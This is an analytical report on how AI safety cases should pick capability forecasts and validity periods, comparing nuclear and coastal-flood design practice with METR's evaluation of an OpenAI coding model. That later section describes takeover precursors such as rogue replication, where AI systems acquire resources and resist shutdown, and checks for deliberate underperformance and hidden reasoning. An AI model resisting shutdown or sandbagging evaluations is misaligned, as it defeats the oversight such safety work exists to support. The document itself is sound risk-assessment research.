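# Choosing Capability Scenarios and Time Horizons for AI Safety Cases

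## Why a safety case needs a forecast

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operating context. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator then decides. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and railways, aviation, petrochemical plants and self-driving cars followed. Earlier safety regulation in such industries consisted mostly of design rules for engineers to follow. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe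 until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

In 2024 researchers began to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and companies have since adopted its terminology. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

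An AI system, the tools around it and competing systems can all become more capable after a safety assessment. A developer who argues that a model is safe to release therefore has to forecast what people will be able to do with it later.

### The four parts, and where time enters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and full account of what a safety case for a frontier model would contain. It divides the case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each part for an invented model.

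The scope is the conditions under which the conclusion holds: which system it covers, what safeguards are in place and who has access. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free online account can use it while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The objectives define "safe enough". The sketch treats the risk as unacceptable if the system has a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports those claims, and can include test results, expert consultations and reports from outside red-teamers (people who try to break the system on purpose).

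Several parts of a safety case involve time. The objective is a rate per year. The evidence in the sketch includes an extrapolation of how much capability the model will gain after release. The scope can also include a period of validity, and Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example.

Their sketched case goes further and adds a buffer made of two allowances. One is a year of expected capability gains from better prompting and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The other is additional training "using over 10% of pre-training compute", pre-training being the first long stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Once the system has passed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. ("Over 10%" is odd wording for an allowance, since it gives a floor where one wants a ceiling. Presumably they had something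 near a tenth in mind.)

The first allowance, a year of *expected gains*, is an amount of capability, and the developer needs a forecast to convert it into a date. If people improve their prompts and tools twice as fast as the developer assumed, they use up the allowance in six months. So the developer needs an estimate of the ordinary pace of improvement before release, and a way to measure afterwards how much of the allowance is left.

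Could a developer keep testing instead of forecasting? Safety engineers do treat the safety case as a living document. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification produced at deployment, whereas engineers in other industries maintain it from the start of development until decommissioning. Buhl and colleagues also want it updated, either at regular intervals or in response to events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals).

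But updating can replace forecasting only if the developer notices the change and acts before harm occurs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen: new kinds of attack could cause harm before the people monitoring for it can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies, and Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for such a release may need more foresight. Even a developer that tests frequently still has to forecast the period until the next test.

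### Why inability arguments decay

Early safety cases for AI mostly rest on an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Goemans and colleagues phrase it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards" and work through the example of hacking.

The developer begins with the easiest route to serious harm, such as a technically literate non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the model can't help with that, it is unlikely to be a concern on harder routes. The developer then chooses stand-in tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver has to recover a hidden string from a target system, and sets a score that separates the non-expert from someone at the next skill level up, a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer runs the tests and shows that the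 model doesn't lift the non-expert above that score. Finally, the developer has to show that the testers got the most out of the model, with good prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on specialised data).

All of those results show only what the model could do on the day of the test. A few months later, someone may have written better scaffolding, or a state may have fine-tuned the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the testers didn't have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability thresholds (the levels at which a developer must add stronger safeguards) conservatively, so that a later increase in capability doesn't make the model dangerous. That is sensible, but nobody can tell how conservative the thresholds need to be without estimating the increase.

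*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, this covers every modification anyone will ever make, and no test of today's model could support it. To defend the claim, a developer has to add a limit, such as "for the next year" or "short of this much retraining", and then justify that limit.

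The decay is worse across generations of models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability tests were enough because models at the time lacked the abilities that certain severe risks require. Buhl and colleagues expected that if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually cross the thresholds for those risks, and developers will then have to argue that something other than a lack of capability prevents the harm.

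The usual successor is a control argument, which Goemans and colleagues state as "the system is not capable of X, given existing safeguards". This is still a claim about what the system can't do, so it can also go out of date. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in a safety case for a fictional robotics company that lets an AI agent write product code. They raise three timing challenges to the part of the case about overseeing that code, one of which is that capability could grow during the period the claim covers.

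### Whose capability?

"AI progress" can mean at least three different things here, and a forecast of one is a poor substitute for a forecast of another.

The narrowest is what people can get out of the released model. Its weights stay the same unless someone retrains it, but people improve its prompts, tools and scaffolding and use more computation for each answer. These gains are called post-deployment enhancements, and the buffer in the sketch above is meant to cover them.

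A safety case for a public chatbot doesn't cover a stronger, unreleased model that the company's own engineers already use. Counting such models also changes the measured trend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated that progress in its models had accelerated by 1.7 times. Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and that METR attributed the difference to including unreleased models. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two estimates is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

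The pattern of AI progress may matter more than any single figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone would fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR regularly measures public models, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A company that used these measurements to forecast its own internal systems could start from a capability level those systems had already passed.

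The broadest meaning is capability across the industry. It affects a single model's safety case indirectly, because techniques for getting more out of one model spread to others. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to watch public leaderboards and developer forums. The familiar charts of AI progress show the best model available at each date. A fixed model doesn't follow that trend by itself, because part of the rise comes from new models replacing old ones.

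British legislators have also begun to separate these matters. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training, safety evidence before release, and safeguards for irreversible release as separate gaps in regulation.

### Two scenarios and a date

Suppose a company wants to release a model that scores 30 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill, and its safety argument fails if the score reaches 60. All the numbers here are invented. Based on earlier models, the company estimates that better tools and prompts will add 10 points a year. This is its central scenario, the capability path it treats as most representative, usually a median or a continued trend. From a few earlier models that improved much faster, the company derives an upper-bound scenario of 22 points a year, a high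 but credible path under which the safety case must still hold.

After one year the model is at 40 on the central path and 52 on the upper one. After two years it is at 50 and 74. Someone looking only at the central path would approve two years, but the upper path crosses 60 after about 16 months. The company chooses 12 months as the design horizon, the period (or amount of further development) over which the safety case must stay true. This leaves a margin of 8 points at the end, even on the upper path.

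The developer also names a review trigger, an event or measurement that ends the case's validity before the planned date. It will retest the model every three months with the best tools then available, and any score above 45 voids the case. With ordinary progress, no retest within the year voids the case. On the upper path, the nine-month retest voids it, roughly seven months before the score would reach 60.

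The central scenario is still useful in this arrangement because the company can plan around it and it keeps the trigger from going off every quarter. But if it is a median, capability has an even chance of exceeding it, so a safety argument that relied on it would be too likely to fail. AISI reasoned similarly about the suggestion that AI performance might level off before severe risks appear. It held that safety work should cover both possibilities because nobody knows whether performance will level off.

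### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Scores on a hacking test can't be used to compare models many years apart, because models soon reach the top of any single test. Forecasters most often use METR's "time horizon" instead, which this report calls the task horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, which is calculated as follows.

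1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, mostly in software, from one-second choices to projects of 30 hours.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where there were no human runs (21 tasks), the researchers estimated.
3. Have the AI attempt every task several times, about eight in the original study, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
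4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve passes 50%, and the length at which it passes 80%.

The curve is p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon. With natural logarithms, a steepness of 1 and an h of two hours, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By their measure, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

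METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the AI has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Task length is based on the time needed by a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who knew the code would be quicker.

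The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's update of November 2026 added longer and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse where the work called for judgment, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AIs designed for them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that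 the benchmark figures badly overstate what models manage in real research. A software task horizon may exaggerate the danger in one field and understate it in another, so a developer who relies on it in a safety case has to show that it tracks the harm in question.

A model's task horizon is measured in hours of human work, while the design horizon of its safety case is measured in calendar months or further training. A model with a two-hour task horizon can therefore have a safety case with a one-year design horizon. The faster task horizons grow, the shorter the design horizon a developer can defend.

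Whatever the unit, a reviewer should expect the developer to justify three choices. For the central scenario, the developer has to say whose capability it describes and why it extrapolates from the right past data. For the upper-bound scenario, they have to say why faster growth isn't credible. For the design horizon, they have to show that the safety argument would hold for that long even if capability followed the upper-bound scenario, with enough time left to withdraw the system or strengthen its safeguards. A developer can lengthen the design horizon by quietly lowering the upper bound, so a reviewer would do well to settle the upper bound before anyone proposes a horizon.

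## How nuclear and flood engineering choose scenarios and design lives

The design horizon and the upper-bound scenario both have precedents in civil engineering. A nuclear power station or a sea wall has a design life, the period for which it must do its job, and its designers have to decide how bad a storm, flood or earthquake it should survive. British regulators have published in some detail how they expect developers to make that decision. Because the sea is rising, the regulators also have to deal with a hazard that gets worse while the structure stands, so their practice is a closer precedent for AI than most engineering.

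### The design-basis event

A design-basis event is the most severe event that a plant must withstand without losing its safety functions. For natural hazards in Britain, it is an event so severe that any given year has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching or exceeding it, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *How does ONR ensure that nuclear licensed sites remain safe against climate change?*

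The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *External Hazards* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, sets out the procedure for choosing which hazards a plant must withstand. The operator lists everything outside the site that could damage the plant, then drops the hazards that are too rare or too weak to matter. For one-off events such as an aircraft crash, "too rare" means less than once in ten million years. For each remaining natural hazard, analysts draw a hazard curve, which plots severity against yearly frequency. They read off the severity at 1 in 10,000 per year, and engineers design the plant to survive it.

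The hazard curve is itself uncertain. Suppose the analysts' best estimate of the 1-in-10,000-year flood is 5 metres, but other defensible assumptions give heights from 4 to 7 metres (the heights are invented). The regulator expects a figure at about the 84th percentile of that distribution rather than the best estimate, so the analysts believe it has roughly a five in six chance of being high enough. An operator may instead use the average estimate for a rarer flood, 1 in 100,000 per year, which can give a similar height.

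Operators also have to look for cliff edges, where a slightly worse event has far worse consequences. For example, still water a few centimetres below the top of a sea wall does no harm, but it floods the site if it rises slightly above the wall. Operators therefore have to show a gap between the design-basis flood and the top of the defences, and then study what rarer events would do to the plant.

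The standard depends on how much harm a failure could do. The 1 in 10,000 figure applies where an accident, with no protective measures working, could give someone off site a radiation dose above 100 millisieverts. (The average person in Britain receives two to three a year.) As the potential dose rises from 1 to 10 millisieverts, the required frequency falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and as the dose rises from 10 to 100, it falls to 1 in 10,000. The operator can skip the formal analysis, with justification, where the dose would be below 1 millisievert off site and below 20 for a worker.

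Regulators seem to have settled on 1 in 10,000 because estimates of rarer natural events were so poor that they might distort the design of the plant, not because they calculated a tolerable risk. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020), a study commissioned by the regulator, could cite only "anecdotal evidence" for this explanation. For man-made hazards, where estimation is less difficult, the figure is 1 in 100,000. Safety reviews in the 1990s found that natural hazards did not dominate the risk at plants built to withstand the 1-in-10,000 event, which gave that figure some support after the fact.

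### From one year to a lifetime

Let p be the chance that an event exceeds the design basis in one year. The chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one exceedance in N years is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a power station with p = 0.0001 and a life of 60 years, this gives a chance of about 0.6%. For a house built to withstand the "hundred-year flood", p is 0.01, and the chance over 30 years is about 26%. The term "hundred-year flood" often leads people to underestimate the risk over a 30-year mortgage.

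The Office for Nuclear Regulation requires operators to justify the extra risk if they want weaker protection for a plant with only a few years left to run. Some operators argue that little time remains for anything to go wrong, but the design basis is set as a probability per year, and the last year of operation is as dangerous as the first. The regulator considers an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 suitable for lifetimes of up to about 100 years. A permanent store for spent fuel would last so long that it would experience its design-basis event repeatedly, unless its designers chose a rarer one.

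### When past frequencies mislead

The formula assumes that p stays the same from year to year, which engineers call stationarity. The best-known attack on this assumption is *Stationarity Is Dead*, a 2008 article in *Science* by the hydrologist Christopher Milly and colleagues. Water engineers had long assumed that rivers fluctuate within an unchanging range, so that a long enough record of past flows shows how often to expect a given flood. Milly and colleagues argued that human-caused warming is shifting both the averages and the extremes of rainfall and river flow, so a frequency measured over the last century describes a climate that no longer exists. They wanted planners to use probabilities that change over time, informed by climate models.

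Suppose that a rising sea doubles the yearly chance of exceedance, p, every ten years, starting from 1 in 10,000. This doubling rate is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The chance of at least one exceedance over 60 years is one minus the product of each year's 1 − p, which comes to about 8.4%, compared with 0.6% if p stayed constant. By the last year, the "1 in 10,000" event has a chance of about 1 in 170.

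Some hydrologists disagreed, including Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby. In their 2015 reply, *Stationarity Is Undead*, they argued that a model with changing probabilities has more parameters to estimate, and that with short records the extra uncertainty can outweigh the gain in realism. They preferred the simpler model unless good evidence from outside the data supported a particular kind of change. Both sides can be right. Past frequencies do mislead when the climate shifts, but fitting a curve to the shift is a poor remedy if the only evidence for the curve is the same short record.

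Instrument records of natural hazards typically cover only 100 to 150 years, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation notes, so a 1-in-10,000-year event is far beyond anything they contain. Analysts estimate its severity with extreme value analysis, a branch of statistics for events more severe than any on record. For weather and coastal flooding, they also need projections to account for climate change.

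### A foreseeable projection and a credible maximum

British regulators require the design basis to include "reasonably foreseeable" climate change over the life of the plant. They also require the developer to test the design against a credible maximum scenario for climate change.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Use of UK Climate Projections 2018 (UKCP18)* (2022), written jointly with the environment agencies of England, Wales and Scotland, sets out how to do both with the Met Office's projections. These mostly follow four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs). Each is a path of greenhouse gas concentrations, numbered by the extra heating it causes by 2100 in watts per square metre. The best estimate of warming above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century is 2.4°C under RCP4.5 and 4.3°C under RCP8.5, with a range of 3.2 to 5.4°C for RCP8.5.

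The nuclear regulator doesn't prescribe a pathway, and it has declined to define "reasonably foreseeable" on the grounds that the answer depends on the site and the technology. It does give a benchmark from the previous projections, under which it generally accepted the 84th percentile of a medium-emissions scenario as cautious enough for the design basis. The Environment Agency, the main flood authority for England, bases its sea-level allowances on the 70th and 95th percentiles of RCP8.5. Scotland's agency uses the 95th percentile of RCP8.5 for sea level but only the 50th for rainfall.

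Each of these percentiles describes the uncertainty within one emissions pathway, and the pathways themselves have no assigned probabilities. The 5% chance that the sea will rise above the 95th percentile for RCP8.5 therefore applies only if emissions follow RCP8.5.

Credible maximum scenarios are "peer-reviewed, high end, plausible scenarios of climate change". The regulators' example is H++, a scenario covering sea level, storm surge, wind and waves that the Met Office published with its 2009 projections. In H++, sea level around Britain rises by 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres by 2100. The main 2009 projections gave a rise of roughly 12 to 76 centimetres by 2095, so even the low end of H++ is above that range.

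Jason Lowe and colleagues at the Met Office produced the H++ range without extrapolating the recent trend. They took the bottom of the range from the highest global figure in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They based the top on indirect geological evidence of how fast the sea rose in the last warm period between ice ages, over 100,000 years ago, and on a physical estimate of how fast glaciers can flow into the sea. They attached no probability to the range and thought the top of it very unlikely this century. They gave reasons to think that the sea could rise that far and to doubt that it could rise much further.

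The regulators were still recommending H++ in 2022, thirteen years after its publication, although Environment Agency comments released by the Office for Nuclear Regulation refer to research on a replacement. The scenario also stops at 2100, and the Environment Agency tells developers not to extrapolate its sea-level figures beyond that date, but some nuclear sites will last well past it. Wilby (2011) considered sea-level rise at proposed British sites over two centuries, to cover decommissioning and the storage of spent fuel. For such periods, the regulators point to exploratory projections that run to 2300, with much wider uncertainty.

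A maximum can also be too severe to be useful. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that analysts who test a plant against an extreme enough event may conclude that no practicable improvement would help. A milder test might have shown them improvements worth making.

### Build for one, stay adaptable to the other

*Principles for Flood and Coastal Erosion Risk Management* (2022), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency, sets out the managed adaptive approach. The developer builds for foreseeable climate change, with some precaution included, and makes sure the defences can be strengthened later if the climate heads towards the credible maximum. Building a sea wall for that maximum from the start could mean spending heavily on protection against a rise that never comes.

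Some of the flexibility is physical. A developer can give a flood wall larger foundations than it needs today, so that a later owner can raise it with little work, or keep a strip of land free behind a flood bank. The rest comes from planning. The developer first takes the measures that make sense under any scenario and puts off the inflexible ones until there is better information. It also sets trigger points in advance, such as a measured sea level, at which work on the next stage must begin.

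The regulators attach conditions to this. The later measures must be technically feasible, and the developer must account for their cost. The plan must cover the full range of risks, including the credible maximum. Somebody must stay responsible for monitoring the triggers, even if the site's owner changes. Each trigger must come early enough for the new protection to be in place when the site needs it. Because some measures can't wait, the regulators expect most nuclear sites to combine precautions in the original design with later adaptation.

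Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in south-west England, uses this arrangement. Its builder designed it as a "dry site", with the vulnerable equipment above the design-basis flood. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, periodic reviews will check the sea-level assumptions behind this design throughout the station's life. If those assumptions stop holding, the operator would have to keep the station safe by other means, which could include adaptive measures already identified in the design.

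Even with periodic review, a nuclear safety case can be out of date before the plant runs, a problem that AI developers may recognise. Some 15 years or more can pass between the regulator's assessment of a new reactor design and the start of operation, which is longer than the normal gap between reviews. The forecasts also change. Evidence that the British climate may be changing faster than anticipated led to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's Themed Inspection on Climate Change*.

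### The dispute over RCP8.5

Having two scenarios helps only if people don't confuse them. In 2011, Keywan Riahi and colleagues described RCP8.5 as a high-emissions path, with about 12 billion people by 2100, slow income growth, heavy coal use and no climate policy. It was at around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Many later studies nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected future.

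In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating RCP8.5, a worst case, as the likely outcome. They pointed out that it needs a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more coal than some estimates say can be recovered. Policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3°C of warming. They worried that confusing the worst case with the likely one would make cutting emissions look harder than it is.

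Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the same year. They found that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, closer than any other pathway, and they expected it to remain the best match until about 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that projected fossil fuel emissions fell well short of the pathway. Other defenders argue that warming depends on how much greenhouse gas is in the air, and that concentrations could approach RCP8.5 levels if thawing permafrost released enough carbon, even if human emissions stayed below the pathway. The IPCC concluded in 2022 that such high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely but that it couldn't rule them out.

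The critics have the stronger argument about the label. A path near the top of the no-policy range was never a sensible central scenario for a world with climate policies. The permafrost argument is a good reason to keep RCP8.5 as a stress test rather than as a central scenario, and a flood authority that plans for its 95th percentile isn't predicting that the sea will rise that far. But people also use a high scenario as the central one because it is convenient. The Met Office's most detailed local projections, at a resolution of 2.2 kilometres, use RCP8.5, and the British regulators suggest them as one source for extreme value analysis. A researcher who needs fine detail may therefore use RCP8.5 without having decided that it is the right scenario.

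### What carries over to AI

AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from these industries, but it is harder to show that they also borrowed the scenarios. Feakins and colleagues quote two founding papers, by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues, on why to use safety cases. Both passages cite the method's record in other industries, and Buhl and colleagues name nuclear power, but neither passage mentions design-basis events or paired climate scenarios. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a year of expected gains plus some extra training, resembles an engineer's allowance for a worsening hazard, but the resemblance doesn't show that they borrowed the idea. Feakins and colleagues also warn that if AI researchers adopt the name without the techniques, success in other industries is no reason to expect success in AI.

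Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, draw on nuclear practice more directly. They compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all these fields combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They want the same for AI, though they concede that the opacity of current models makes firm guarantees hard to give. Their subject is risk modelling in general, which is broader than choosing a capability path for a safety case.

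The two-scenario structure transfers well to AI, provided the "foreseeable" scenario is also cautious. In nuclear safety, that projection sits at something like the 84th percentile of a medium path, so an AI developer who designs its safeguards for a median forecast and treats the upper bound as a contingency would be laxer than a nuclear operator. Grading the standard by possible harm also transfers, since a spelling checker doesn't need the same upper bound as a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software.

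Adaptability also applies to AI safety cases, where a review trigger serves the same purpose as a marked level on a tide gauge. It is harder to rely on for AI because there may be less time to respond. Even at the top of the H++ range, the sea rises by less than two centimetres a year on average, so a site owner has years to raise a wall. An AI developer may have months between a worrying test result and a dangerous capability, so it needs stronger safeguards that are ready to switch on. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot add safeguards to the copies other people hold.

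The exceedance formula fits less well. Storms in different years are roughly independent, but if AI progress is fast this year, it will probably be fast next year too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that progress follows a dangerous path. If each year brought an independent 5% chance, the risk over ten years would be 40%. If the 5% reflects uncertainty about which path the world is already on, it stays at 5% over any number of years. A developer has to decide which kind of uncertainty it faces before calculating a horizon. People also react to safeguards, unlike storms, and nuclear regulators mostly leave deliberate attacks to separate security guidance.

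The precedent helps least with evidence. A century of tide-gauge readings is a short record from which to estimate a 1-in-10,000-year flood, and METR's task-horizon series begins with a model from 2019. But Lowe and colleagues could also use a physical limit from outside the record, the speed at which ice can move, to help set the top of H++. Whether AI progress follows any comparable law is disputed, and no one has yet found a limit on its speed that a reviewer could use in the same way. For now, a developer who proposes an upper-bound scenario has to start from the measured trend and argue how far progress could depart from it.

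## Extrapolating measured trends to an upper bound

In November 2025 METR extrapolated a trend in this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* is an evaluation report rather than a full safety case, but it includes a period (six months), an upper-bound scenario (a task horizon of 20 hours) and a reason for thinking that a model at that bound would still pose little risk.

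METR considered two developments that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. In the first, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who have no AI help. In the second, which METR calls rogue replication, AI systems obtain the resources they need to run without humans and keep them when people try to shut the systems down. Either could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so METR tried to bound what OpenAI might build over the next six months as well as what the current model could do. (Its earlier report on GPT-5 had covered further development up to a given gain in capability. METR switched to calendar time because the old definition was circular.)

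### From under three hours to twenty

METR ran the model on its original 170 tasks and estimated a 50% task horizon of 162 minutes. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval (350 minutes) was almost five times the lower end (75 minutes).

METR used a hierarchical bootstrap to carry that uncertainty into the forecast. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which data happened to be sampled, by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the existing data, with replacement, and redoing the whole calculation. A hierarchical bootstrap draws in stages, in this case families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual attempts at each task. Each resample gives an estimate of the model's task horizon, h₀, and of the doubling time, D, for OpenAI's models over the past few years.

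Both numbers come from the same draw, which matters because their errors are correlated. A draw with many easy tasks raises the horizons of OpenAI's older models as well as the new one, so it shifts the trend line up more than it changes its slope.

Each draw then gives a forecast for t days after the model's release:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^((t + 60) / D)

The 60 days are an allowance for unreleased models. OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house for some time before the public release in November, so progress could have been further along than the release date implied. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had given it any information about this. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the forecasts, so only one draw in forty was higher. For April 2026, the 97.5th percentile was 13 hours 25 minutes.

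METR acknowledged that there are many ways to do such an extrapolation. It believed most would give results below 20 hours if they assumed a similarly steady trend, and it used 20 hours as its bound.

The 97.5th percentile covers uncertainty about the numbers in the formula but not the chance that the formula is wrong. A percentile of sea-level rise within a single emissions pathway has the same limitation.

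Much of the bound's height comes from uncertainty about the model's starting time horizon. Mid-April 2026 was 147 days after the release, or 207 with METR's allowance. If the true horizon in November was 350 minutes, the top of the interval, a doubling time of about 170 days is enough to reach 13 hours 25 minutes in 207 days. The long-run average doubling time was about seven months, or a little over 200 days. METR's "worst case" therefore required progress only slightly faster than average, provided the model's true horizon was already well above its point estimate.

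### Why METR thought 20 hours was safe

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person longer than 20 hours. METR's examples of such tasks include rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of tic-tac-toe. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or 5 hours, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

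METR's case against a tenfold research speed-up is based on the time people spend checking AI's work. If reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes an engineer a tenth of the time it would take to write the code by hand, the engineer can't work more than ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. METR thought checking probably takes longer than that in at least some areas. A tenfold speed-up would then require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight, which is implausible given so many failures. Rogue replication looked even less likely, since a model would have to carry out complex operations reliably while law enforcement and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

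METR added that AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) tend to do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI, although models at the time had task horizons of about an hour.

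Later evidence mostly supports METR on this last point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its general capability index. Naam used company data to estimate the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark gave values 33 and 41 times higher. Some of that gap exists because the horizons are measured in different people's working time, and a specialist might be up to ten times quicker than the people METR timed. After a full tenfold correction, the benchmark values are still three or four times too high.

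METR's tenfold threshold is ambiguous, though. By autumn 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken literally, that exceeds the threshold, yet Anthropic's measured rate of progress had only about doubled. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who finishes their own tasks 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to run. A developer who reuses METR's argument should say whether "tenfold" applies to individual tasks or to the company's rate of progress, since the two can differ by a factor of about six.

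METR judged a task horizon of 20 hours to be below the dangerous level, but it also didn't say what that level is, so a reviewer can't calculate the safety margin. The assessment left out misuse, including help with biological or chemical weapons, and it didn't cover sabotage by AI inside the company in general. A developer would need separate arguments for those.

### What METR took on trust

METR's conclusion holds only if the trend does not break. METR said it could not rule out a break caused by, for example, an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also noted that it had been forecasting from the trend for only about eight months.

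Other conditions came from OpenAI, which told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's capabilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting the results. It also said it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It did check 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, but it described its evidence on this question as weak.

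The allowance for unreleased models also depends on OpenAI. After choosing 60 days, METR received confidential information that it believed justified the 20-hour bound. Outside readers cannot check this. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, but warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

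Two months may be too short an allowance. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. When METR published its report in early November, the first had been unreleased for at least three months. This case involves a different company a year later, so it doesn't show that METR was wrong about OpenAI. But if METR had allowed 120 days, its April value would have risen from 13 hours to about 16 hours with a seven-month doubling time, or about 21 hours with an 89-day doubling time.

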